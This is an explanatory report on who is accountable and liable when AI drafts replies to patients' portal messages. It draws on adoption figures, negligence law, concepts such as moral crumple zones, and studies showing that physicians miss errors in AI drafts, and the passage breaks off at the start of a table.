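# Clinicians' accountability and liability when AI answers patients on their behalf

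## What happens when an AI answers a message meant for a doctor?

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients message their clinicians and see their records. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have one, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Patients who write about a test result or a new symptom expect an answer from the doctor or the doctor's office, and until recently a person typed it. Since 2023, a growing number of hospitals have used a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to draft these answers. AI software that composes, rewrites or sends messages between patients and clinicians is an AI intermediary. Its use leaves open who is accountable for a message and who pays if the message causes harm.

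### Why hospitals wanted help with messages

Patients message their clinicians far more than they used to. Jane Long and colleagues at New York University examined the records of 140 million patients at 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics for a research letter that JAMA published in June 2026. Patients wrote an average of 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153% (HealthDay, 2026). Telephone calls fell by only 6% over the same years, and office visits returned to between two and three per patient per year, according to NYU Langone Health, whose researchers led the study. The messages therefore mostly added to the existing work of calls and visits.

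In at least one large health system, patient portal requests for medical advice have kept growing well past the pandemic. Emory Healthcare in Georgia received 172,530 in December 2023 and 268,087 in December 2025 (Snider, 2026, *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*).

Much of this work is unpaid. Medicare has billing codes for portal replies, but they apply only when the exchange involves medical decision-making and takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A two-minute answer about a refill can't be billed under those codes. One of the 366 studies in the review, which covered more than 1,700 physicians, linked requests for medical advice to significantly more after-hours work, with a heavier burden on specialists. *Phone calls stable, but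 patient portal messages keep piling up* (Robeznieks, 2025) reported a 9.9% rise in the time that medical subspecialists spend in the record system outside working hours. An editorial that accompanied the JAMA letter urged health systems to reserve time for the inbox in clinicians' schedules, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. Software that drafts replies seemed to offer another way to ease the burden.

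### From the patient's question to the reply

Most live trials of such software have run in products from Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, whose patient portal is called MyChart. Epic introduced its drafting tool as Augmented Response Technology and now offers it as part of Art, its set of AI tools for clinicians.

*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, uses AI to draft replies to patients. Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. The software first sorts her message into one of four classes: general questions, test results, medications, or paperwork. It then assembles a prompt, the text that the model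 receives, from instructions for that class of message, her question, items from her record such as her age, allergies and medications, and the most recent clinical note. OpenAI's GPT-4, running within Epic's system, returns an AI draft, a reply that a clinician sees before anything goes to the patient. The model has the information it needs to warn her if warfarin is on her medication list, but it may lack that information if another hospital prescribed the drug and nobody updated the list.

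The clinician sees the question and the draft together. At NYU Langone, clinicians could start from the draft, write a reply from scratch, or go to their usual reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. They could also choose not to reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the software there drafted an answer to every incoming message, including the 80% that got no reply. If the clinician approves the draft, with or without edits, it goes out under the clinician's name and becomes a reviewed reply.

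The software has become more complex since those trials. Emory's version now uses 16 categories and can assign several to one message. It builds the prompt from "snippets", which are short instructions or items of data that belong to a category, so a question about changing a dose after a blood test draws on the snippets for medications and for results. Emory moved to the model GPT-5.1 in April 2026. Emory's original prompts had the model leave a row of asterisks where the clinician should add something, such as after a very brief answer to a question about a diagnosis.

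Many AI drafts still need editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six Mayo Clinic clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages that called for clinical judgment. They thought about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with roughly 70% for two systems that the clinic manages itself and that can search its records before answering. These figures are the clinicians' impressions, and nobody timed them editing the drafts.

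Clinicians' use of the drafts is harder to measure than their access to them. Epic (2026) reported in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers were using its AI, but that figure also covers tools for writing visit notes, handling insurance paperwork and dealing with patients directly. An older count for the drafting feature alone was nearly 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems, according to EMARKETER's *Physicians are using genAI to respond to their patients’ MyChart messages*, which cited a 2024 New York Times report.

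WashU IT reports that BJC HealthCare and Washington University in St. Louis, whose clinicians receive more than 5 million portal messages a year, have extended the tool to all their outpatient providers. Columbia University's medical center deployed it across the organisation in December 2024; clinicians there replied faster when they used a draft but did no less after-hours work overall, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*.

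In the early trials, clinicians used only 17.5% of AI drafts at UW Health and 19.4% at NYU Langone. UW Health's figure rose to 35.8% after 17 nurses joined and the hospital gave more training. These numbers date from 2023 and 2024 and involve older models, so they are a poor guide to present use. The rise at UW Health still suggests that use depends a good deal on who answers the messages.

### Who reads the text before the patient does

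In the tool's basic design, a clinician reads each draft and decides what to do with it. If that clinician is the doctor the patient wrote to, they can check the draft against their memory of the patient as well as the record. *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, one of whom described the resulting message as "practically sent in my name, but it's not necessarily written by me."

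A nurse or an assistant often handles the message first. Epic (2026) advertises Art on its home page as a tool that drafts replies for nurses to review, edit and send. Emory gives access to nurses, physicians and other advanced practitioners once they have passed a quiz and attested that they understand the AI's limitations. In the American Medical Association's *Never terse, always on*, a physician at Ochsner Health in Louisiana says staff using the drafts can handle the vast majority of patients' comments. Nurses at UCHealth in Colorado liked the tool better than physicians there did, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses like AI for MyChart messages* lists less need to forward messages among their reasons. This saves work, but it also means staff may answer a question addressed to a doctor without the doctor ever seeing it. One of the Irvine physicians worried that overworked medical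 assistants "may just point and click".

AI can also work on both sides of the exchange. *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication*, a talk by Tai-Seale (2025), showed a long, upset message from a patient who objected to how her doctor had summarised her life, followed by an AI rewrite intended to make it sound less angry. The rewrite is short and calm, but it reduces a coma, and an account of twenty years of poisoning and strangling that ended with her husband's suicide, to "health issues and a difficult marriage". A clinician who received only the rewrite would miss facts that bear on her care. If a model also drafted the reply, neither the patient nor the clinician would be reading the other's own words. The rewrite was a demonstration of what such a tool could do, and the clinic had received the patient's original message.

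The remaining possibility is that an AI-written reply reaches the patient before any clinician has read it. BJC and Washington University don't allow this with their drafting tool and require a member of the care team to approve every message. Some newer services do send unreviewed answers, and Epic is exploring AI agents for routine visits, according to an October report (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*).

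### Accountability, liability and negligence

Accountability means having to answer for an act, whether to a patient, an employer, a professional regulator or one's own conscience. Liability is narrower, because it is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. One can easily arise without the other. Suppose the clinician approves a draft telling the warfarin patient that ibuprofen is fine, and a pharmacist stops the patient before she takes any. The clinician must still explain the approval, perhaps to a medical board, but owes the patient no compensation because she wasn't injured. A hospital, meanwhile, may have to pay for an employee's mistake that none of its managers knew about.

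A patient who did come to harm would most likely sue in negligence, and would have to prove four things. The first is that the clinician owed her a duty of care, which treating a patient normally establishes. The second is that the clinician breached that duty by falling short of the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. Here she would argue that such a clinician would have looked at her medication list before approving the draft. The third is causation, which requires her to show that she took the ibuprofen because of the reply and would not otherwise have bled. If the bleeding began before the reply arrived, the claim fails on causation even though the advice was bad. The fourth is that she suffered actual harm.

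A wrong answer does not by itself establish negligence, which depends on how the clinician acted. A clinician who checked the record properly and had no reason to suspect that the list was incomplete might have a good defence. One who approved the same message after a glance would have a weaker one.

A patient can also seek compensation from someone other than the individual clinician, through vicarious liability or product liability. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, so a hospital can owe a patient money for a nurse's negligence even if the hospital itself was not careless. Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm that a defective product causes.

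### Author, signer and designer

When a doctor types a reply, the same person decides what kind of answer to give, chooses the words and signs them. An AI draft divides that work. A language model writes the words, but no court can order it to pay damages and no medical board can discipline it. The clinician signs the reply, whether they changed a great deal of the draft or nothing. People in several organisations have already decided what sort of reply the model will tend to write. At UW Health, OpenAI supplied the model, Epic chose the model's settings and did not let the hospital adjust them, and the hospital's own staff customised the prompts.

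Those design choices can be clinical ones. Emory's original prompts told the model to write as an experienced clinician "well acquainted with the patient", although it is not one. Snider reports that after the upgrade to GPT-5.1, the drafts tended to include guidance about possible worsening symptoms. The fix was a snippet telling the model to leave out precautionary advice on urgent or emergency care unless explicitly instructed to include it. There is a case for that at Emory, where policy requires staff to telephone patients whose symptoms need investigation. But the instruction applies across many conversations, and the clinician who signs a draft may not know it exists. If a patient with worsening symptoms stays at home because the reply did not mention the emergency room, the message carries the clinician's name even though someone else decided to leave the warning out.

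## Do doctors feel responsible for replies they did not write?

Doctors who have used AI-drafted replies mostly say they feel responsible for them. The most direct evidence comes from the University of California, Irvine, where Hu and colleagues interviewed physicians in a pilot of Epic's drafting tool. Those physicians accepted responsibility for the replies so long as they could read and change each one before it went out. Studies of doctors elsewhere, which mostly concern other medical uses of AI, found more anxiety, much of it about who gets the blame when something goes wrong. There is little conflict between these findings, because a doctor can believe that checking a draft is her job and still think it unfair to take all the blame for a mistake that began in the software.

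### The Irvine interviews

Irvine's pilot began in July 2023 with a few early adopters and was open to all of the centre's physicians by May 2024. Between April and July 2024, Hu and colleagues emailed everyone in the pilot and recruited 21 volunteers who had used the tool for at least three months. They interviewed each for about half an hour. Most practised internal or family medicine, and 16 had been in the pilot for three to six months. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether the physicians saw any ethical issues in using the tool. The researchers sorted the answers into five themes: human oversight, transparency and consent, patients' misunderstanding of the AI's role, privacy, and where ethical responsibility lies.

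The physicians cared most about oversight. Twelve of the 21 had no ethical objection to AI drafts as long as a physician reviewed each one and had the final say over its content. One of them called the practice "fully ethical" on that condition. Three physicians explicitly opposed letting the software reply without review.

One physician said that approving an AI draft was no different from signing off a reply by a nurse or a resident, a doctor still in training. Medicine has long let one person take responsibility for another's words, so the comparison is natural. But it describes the duty to check better than it describes how easy the checking is. A doctor who signs a resident's reply usually knows how good that resident is, can ask why they wrote what they did, and can expect them to learn from a correction. A resident who makes mistakes also risks their own career. A doctor may learn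 how the drafting tool tends to write, but a new model or a changed instruction can alter that without the doctor knowing.

Four physicians addressed fault directly, and all four placed it with the user. If a doctor sends a draft without vetting it properly, one said, "the ethics is on the part of the physician, not the AI". Another thought the important question was whether the physician had taken the time to think about the reply, an issue that existed long before AI drafts. The worry about overworked medical assistants clicking through drafts fits this theme a little awkwardly, because the user is the assistant, but someone else decided how many messages the assistant had to handle in an afternoon.

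Some of the physicians thought a disclaimer was enough to tell patients about the AI, while others wanted patients to consent. Several feared that a disclaimer would make patients think a bot had answered them, and one expected complaints from patients charged for AI-drafted messages. A psychiatrist avoided the drafts, or deleted the disclaimer, for patients with what the psychiatrist called "technology paranoia". Few of the physicians worried about privacy, because the tool was part of a record system they already trusted with patients' data.

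These findings come from physicians at one academic centre who volunteered twice, first for the pilot and then for the interview, so they were probably friendlier to AI than their colleagues. They used tools from 2023 and 2024, and the pilot at that point included no nurses, who do much of this work elsewhere. Hu and colleagues also report no case in which a draft injured a patient, so the physicians were accepting responsibility in principle, before it had any consequences for them. The researchers do not entirely share the physicians' view of fault. They point out that developers, designers, data suppliers and regulators also shape the risks.

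### Doctors who worry about blame

The Canadian Medical Protective Association defends doctors in legal disputes, serves about 95% of the country's practising physicians, and runs a helpline for them. In *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues (2026) reviewed the helpline's files from March 2023 to February 2025. Of the 12,135 files, 275 dealt with technology and 46 with AI, and 40 of those 46 came from family medicine. The questions fell into eight themes, none of which was message drafts. Many of the questions concerned AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and write the clinical note.

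The callers asked about negligence claims, complaints to the provincial bodies that license doctors, and whether a vendor's contract would protect them if the AI made an error. That protection often depends on an indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to bear another's losses from legal claims. The files contain advisers' summaries of the calls, not the doctors' own words, and fewer than one file in 250 concerned AI. People who call a legal helpline are already worried, so the study is good evidence of what doctors worry about but poor evidence of how many are worried.

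Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners about ChatGPT and two similar chatbots in February 2024, through a professional website. About 34% expected such tools to increase their risk of legal action, 20% expected no change, 2% expected a decrease and 44% did not know. (The paper's text swaps the first two figures; these follow its table.) One GP wrote, "who will take the blame????" Another thought doctors would welcome AI more if the litigation risk were reduced or removed. A third GP feared that a patient would sue because the doctor had not ordered the many tests ChatGPT had suggested. The survey used a convenience sample and asked about chatbots in medicine generally, not about AI-drafted replies to patients.

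The most reluctant doctors were in China. For *Perceptions and Attitudes of Chinese Oncologists Toward Endorsing AI-Driven Chatbots*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 oncologists from four hospitals by telephone in late 2024, recruiting them through the lead researcher's professional network. Seven had recommended a chatbot to a patient, and 19 said they were reluctant to use one in clinical practice. Most raised liability, including some who had already recommended a chatbot. One would not recommend a tool without knowing "that I'm safe from the liabilities". Another said that patients tend to trust whatever a doctor or hospital suggests, so if the advice is wrong, the doctor is in trouble along with the developer.

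These oncologists were in a different position from the physicians at Irvine, because a doctor who sends a patient to a chatbot never sees the answer. That is closer to an unreviewed reply than to a draft. The Irvine physicians accepted responsibility on the condition that they controlled the text, while the oncologists had no control over it and did not want to answer for it. Nationality and specialty may explain some of the difference, but both groups applied much the same rule, that doctors are responsible for a reply only if they control what it says.

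American doctors in general also want clear rules on liability. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 about AI of all kinds. It asked them to rank seven possible regulatory actions by importance for their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, 3.0, and 31% of the 1,419 who answered put them first. Monitoring of AI products after their release came next at 3.4. The ranking doesn't show what doctors think the liability rules should be. A doctor who thinks that whoever signs a message should be responsible for it could have ranked the options in the same way as one who wants the vendor to be liable.

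Some doctors already assume they will be blamed when AI makes a mistake. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, quotes one who imagined a colleague trusting a machine's judgment about a patient who then died by suicide. "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know," the doctor said. Patients seem to agree. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, a study of AI scribes, 64.1% of patients held physicians accountable for medical errors linked to the software, 24.3% held vendors accountable and 10.7% held hospitals accountable.

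### The moral buffer

Researchers who studied cockpits, weapons and power stations asked how automation affects the person in charge of it long before hospitals had language models. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) proposed the term "moral buffer" for a device or process that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. A computer keeps the person affected out of sight. It also looks like an authority, and users may come to treat it as the decision-maker. Her medical example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to help judge when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who relied on it heavily enough might come to feel that the computer had made the decision to turn off life support. Cummings presents this as a danger to design against and doesn't report any case of a doctor saying so.

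She supports the part about distance with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to another person. When they could see that person, 70% refused to continue, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight and out of contact. Doctors can't see the patient when they answer a portal message, with or without AI, so there may have been some buffering even when they typed every reply themselves. An AI draft could add a sense that the words belong to somebody else.

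The Irvine physicians said repeatedly that they were answerable for the reply, which counts modestly against the idea of a moral buffer. If a buffer exists, it works while a clinician is getting through a queue at the end of the day, and an interview about ethics is a different setting. One physician also expected overworked assistants to click without reading, but few of us would describe ourselves that way to a researcher.

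Cummings describes an experiment with a more hopeful result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid, and required some of them to justify their strategies and results. Those who had to do so showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and did better at the task overall. Putting a clinician's name on a reply might have a similar effect, but that probably depends on whether the clinician expects anyone to ask about it. For a routine answer about a refill, they may reasonably expect that nobody will.

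Sharing the work may also weaken the sense of responsibility. Cummings cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they do it in a group, and suspects that the computer becomes another member of the group. If software drafts a reply, a nurse approves it and the doctor the patient wrote to never opens it, each person has someone else to rely on. None of the studies above interviewed everyone involved in such a process.

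### Crumple zones and liability sinks

A moral buffer makes a person feel less responsible than they are. Two later ideas describe people who get more blame than their control justifies. Both problems could affect the same nurse, who might approve a draft that hardly feels like hers and then take all the blame for it.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame while the technology's reputation survives. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident much worse by shutting off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. They did so because no instrument showed them the water level directly, and they had to infer it from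 a tank that gave a misleading indication. Newspapers reported human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident started.

Approving a drafted reply resembles the operators' situation only in part. A clinician who tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, because the medication list in front of her omitted the warfarin, has also acted on a faulty display. People who know only that a doctor approved bad advice will blame the doctor, much as the patients in the AI scribe study did. But she has options that the operators lacked. No alarms are sounding, the whole draft is in plain English, and she can delete it or telephone the patient. She is vulnerable mainly to what the draft doesn't show, such as information the software never retrieved and instructions she has never read. Elish also describes blame that other people assign to an operator,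 whereas the doctors at Irvine assigned it to themselves, before any accident had happened.

The liability sink is the legal version of the idea. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, a component that draws heat away from the rest of a machine. Their example is a program that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it, but may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If the patient comes to harm, the doctor absorbs the liability for a recommendation she had no part in producing. The article's statement of interests describes its first author, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, as "a potential liability sink". The article is mainly about British law.

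An employer usually pays the damages, but Lawton and colleagues write that vicarious liability still requires a finding that the clinician was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally, whoever pays. Clinicians involved in a patient's injury sometimes develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and researchers call them "second victims". Learning what went wrong is one of the things that help them recover, but Lawton and colleagues suspect that this is harder when nobody can explain why the AI produced its answer.

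Mostafapour and colleagues say their files support the concern about liability sinks, and the questions about indemnity do show doctors trying to avoid becoming one. The British comments suggest the same. This is evidence of what doctors fear, but a survey of clinicians can't establish whether courts and juries really put the blame on them. The insulin program is also a harder case than most drafted replies. A doctor often can't reconstruct how a program weighed a patient's data, but she can usually tell whether a sentence about ibuprofen is correct, provided she stops to think about it and has the right medication list.

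### Is approving a draft any different from writing one?

In *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, Armitage (2025) argues that a clinician who reviews, edits and approves an AI-written clinical document is as accountable for it as for one written without AI, and must fix any errors or clumsy wording before approving it. He was answering an article that had found accountability for such documents ambiguous. His view is close to what the Irvine physicians said. One advantage of it is that patients know whom to ask and clinicians can't excuse bad advice by blaming the software. Another is that it requires no new theory of responsibility, since doctors have been signing text drafted by other people for generations.

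However, Armitage limits his argument to documents that summarise something the clinician wrote or said. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a visit was in the room, and can compare the text with her memory and notes. A reply to a patient often contains advice that no clinician has yet given. To check the sentence about ibuprofen, the doctor has to do the clinical thinking that the draft seems to make unnecessary, and the record she checks it against may be incomplete. She can still be fully accountable for the answer, but she can approve a draft without asking whether ibuprofen is safe for this patient, a question she could hardly avoid if she wrote the reply herself.

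Hurry makes that omission more likely. Armitage could fairly answer that hurry is not new either, and that a doctor who signs a resident's letter without reading it has no excuse. That seems right, but it leaves out the manager who set the pace. If a clinic gives its nurses forty drafts to approve in twenty minutes, a nurse who misses an error has still approved it, but the clinic has set a pace at which someone was going to miss one. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of AI in surgical consent, holds that clinicians and institutions remain responsible for the systems they select, configure, approve and use, and that having a human "in the loop" does not settle who is responsible. On this view, both the nurse and the clinic are responsible for the error.

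Mandatory use raises a further difficulty, because the Irvine physicians' acceptance rested on having control. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much control people need before they feel responsible. In its experiment, 274 members of the public supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds in each to choose from a list of six actions. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, so different groups had six, four, two or one left. The researchers made the last flight crash whatever participants chose, then asked them who was morally responsible.

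People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-option group also thought they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. Participants could always reject every action, but the single-option group did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues think this group did not see rejecting the action as a real choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone. Although people in this group felt less responsible themselves, they held the developer about as responsible as the other groups did.

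By this reasoning, a clinician who can edit a draft, ignore it or start again should feel responsible for what she sends. She may feel less so if her employer requires her to use the drafts and her schedule leaves no time to write anything else. She may still be able to open a blank reply, but that choice becomes something like the option to reject every action. The participants were laypeople dealing with a drone rather than a patient, and doctors' professional training ought to make them harder to sway. The result also concerns how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are.

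The American Medical Association's policy is that hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible when the required use of a particular AI product leads to harmful errors, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Clinicians were mostly not required to use the drafting tool in its early form. In the first trials, those at UW Health and NYU Langone left more than four in five drafts unused, which would have been very unlikely if use had been mandatory.

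### What they say and what they do

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Hu and colleagues asked physicians about reviewing drafts but did not compare their answers with records of how long each physician kept a draft open or what they changed. A doctor can sincerely believe that every reply needs careful review and still approve a draft within seconds on a bad evening.

Clinicians' behavior in the early pilots broadly matches what they say. Guo and colleagues reviewed the published trials and found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them, so they presumably read them. This is limited evidence that they checked the content, though, because someone can fix the tone of a message and miss a wrong dose. The edits might also show only that the drafts were bad, in which case clinicians will be more tempted to approve drafts without reading them as the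 drafts improve.

Fear of blame does not seem to keep doctors away from AI. Of the 205 British GPs who had used a chatbot in clinical work, 64 (31%) expected it to increase their legal risk, compared with 34% of GPs who had never used one. The two groups differed much more in how many said they did not know, at 27% of users and 48% of non-users. In China, 19 of the 24 oncologists were reluctant to use chatbots in practice and seven had recommended one, so at least two of the reluctant ones had done so. The share of American physicians who told the AMA that they used AI to draft portal replies rose from 9% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, while they ranked liability first among the problems they wanted regulators to fix.

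## Can a doctor reviewing a draft catch its mistakes?

Doctors catch some of the mistakes in AI drafts, but in tests they have missed many others, including dangerous ones. Their review is the main safeguard on these tools, and health systems such as BJC require it before a message goes out. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what medical AI produces. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in this role "the final filter". A careless review can expose the clinician to a negligence claim, but only after the patient has received the bad advice.

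### Four flawed drafts

The most direct test is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit AI drafts replying to 18 patient messages, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, which are listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medication, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

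At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited a flawed draft but left the mistake in.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just "sent" at least one reply with an error in it. They had some reason to trust the drafts, since 14 of the 18 had no errors.

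This was a small study with invented patients. A doctor might have noticed more if they knew the child, or less if they had forty messages waiting. Every message came with a draft, so the study can't show how many of these physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without one.

### Anchoring and automation bias

An earlier experiment suggests that a draft can also change what doctors tell the patient. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients. An oncologist edited the questions for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted answers. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first wrote their own replies to messages, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

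The oncologists judged that the drafts posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of their 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it. The experiment took place in 2023 with GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to drafts from current models.

The drafts' effect on the doctors' own answers may last longer. Replies the doctors wrote by hand averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the handwritten replies. The drafts told patients to come in less often than the handwritten replies did, and more often offered education and self-care advice. When two doctors answered the same message by hand, their agreement on clinical content was barely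 better than chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). With drafts, kappa rose to 0.52.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own, as intended. Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgment towards it. A more innocent explanation is that the drafts contained useful material the doctors would have included if they had had time to type it. That would explain the extra education, but not why a doctor would drop an instruction to come in.

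In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine Indian eye surgeons to answer common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes with drafts from GPT-4o. When the surgeons could edit a draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One surgeon left in advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". Another thought the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". By contrast, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that clinicians in the early live trial at UW Health used only 2.6% of AI drafts with little or no editing. The questions in India were simpler and the model was newer, so the surgeons may have had less to correct, but they also had less practice at correcting drafts.

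A draft can anchor a doctor no matter who or what wrote it. Automation bias overlaps with anchoring but depends on the doctor's trust in the machine. Experience only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

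The run of correct suggestions at the start points to a problem with any good drafting tool, which is that people monitor reliable machines less closely. AHRQ warns that clinicians may miss an AI's errors because it makes so few. Biro and colleagues thought this might have happened to the physicians in their study, who mostly saw good drafts.

### Hurry and omissions

AHRQ also says that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, but an experiment with pathologists suggests that it may not become more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 assessments they abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice from an AI. The rate was about 7% with or without time pressure, but under pressure their final estimates were further from the truth. This comparison is only descriptive, because too few cases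 remained for a statistical test. If it holds for messages, a hurried doctor may accept bad drafts about as often as an unhurried one but end up further from the right answer when she does.

Hospitals bought the software partly to save time, so slow review is hard to defend to a busy clinic. A doctor who checks the medication list, reads the last two notes and corrects the wording may save no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that checking and correcting a draft can even take longer than writing the reply. In discussing their Mayo Clinic results, Cao and colleagues say that even a draft that seems to need no editing still needs checking against the record.

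Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, explains that the reviewer has to notice something absent from the text. A wrong drug name, by contrast, is visible in the draft. In the reply about the sick child, every sentence about stomach viruses could have been true. To see what was wrong, a physician had to read the parent's message, think of diabetes and realise that the draft hadn't mentioned it.

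In a small audit of emergency department notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 AI drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the fabrication, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A doctor who knows what happened to the patient can spot an invented splint fairly easily. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians who wrote notes for the same cases by hand left out the same item 58% of the time, which suggests that many of those items weren't important.

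Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, looked for a similar pattern in live use at Stanford. They ran an AI error checker over 1,570 of Epic's drafts from late 2024 and early 2025, of which clinicians had used 132. The checker counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians seem to avoid the bad ones. The used drafts had fewer obvious faults, such as the wrong name in the greeting or another patient's data, but failures to direct a patient to more urgent care were slightly more common in them, by 1.1 percentage points.

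That last difference fits the theory about omissions but is very weak evidence for it. The drafts that clinicians used contained only 36 errors, so one or two could account for the difference. The checker also examined the drafts, not the final replies, so clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending them.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows how the drafts and the review combine:

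errors reaching patients = drafts sent × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a health system generates 50,000 drafts in a year and its clinicians use 19.4% of them, the rate at NYU Langone in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. They would send 9,700 replies that began as AI drafts. Assume that 7.1% of those drafts carry a risk of severe harm, as the Boston oncologists judged, and that clinicians catch a third of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did. About 460 replies a year would then reach patients with a risk of severe harm (9,700 × 0.071 × 0.67).

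The figure of 460 is not a reliable estimate for any real hospital, because the calculation mixes cancer questions from 2023 with primary care messages and assumes that doctors catch dangerous errors about as often as trivial ones. It also doesn't account for clinicians discarding the worst drafts, as they seem to do at Stanford. The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. A physician who checked 100 of the Stanford drafts found at least one fault in 57, but that sample deliberately included a large share of drafts that the software had already flagged.

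The formula is more useful for showing what happens when drafts improve and clinicians check them less carefully. In the table below, only the first row uses the studies' figures throughout. The other rows replace some of them with assumed values. The 88% detection rate comes from *For the record*, which reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That rate is probably optimistic for replies to patients, because reviewers of a dictated note can compare it with what the doctor said.

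| Scenario | Drafts sent | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
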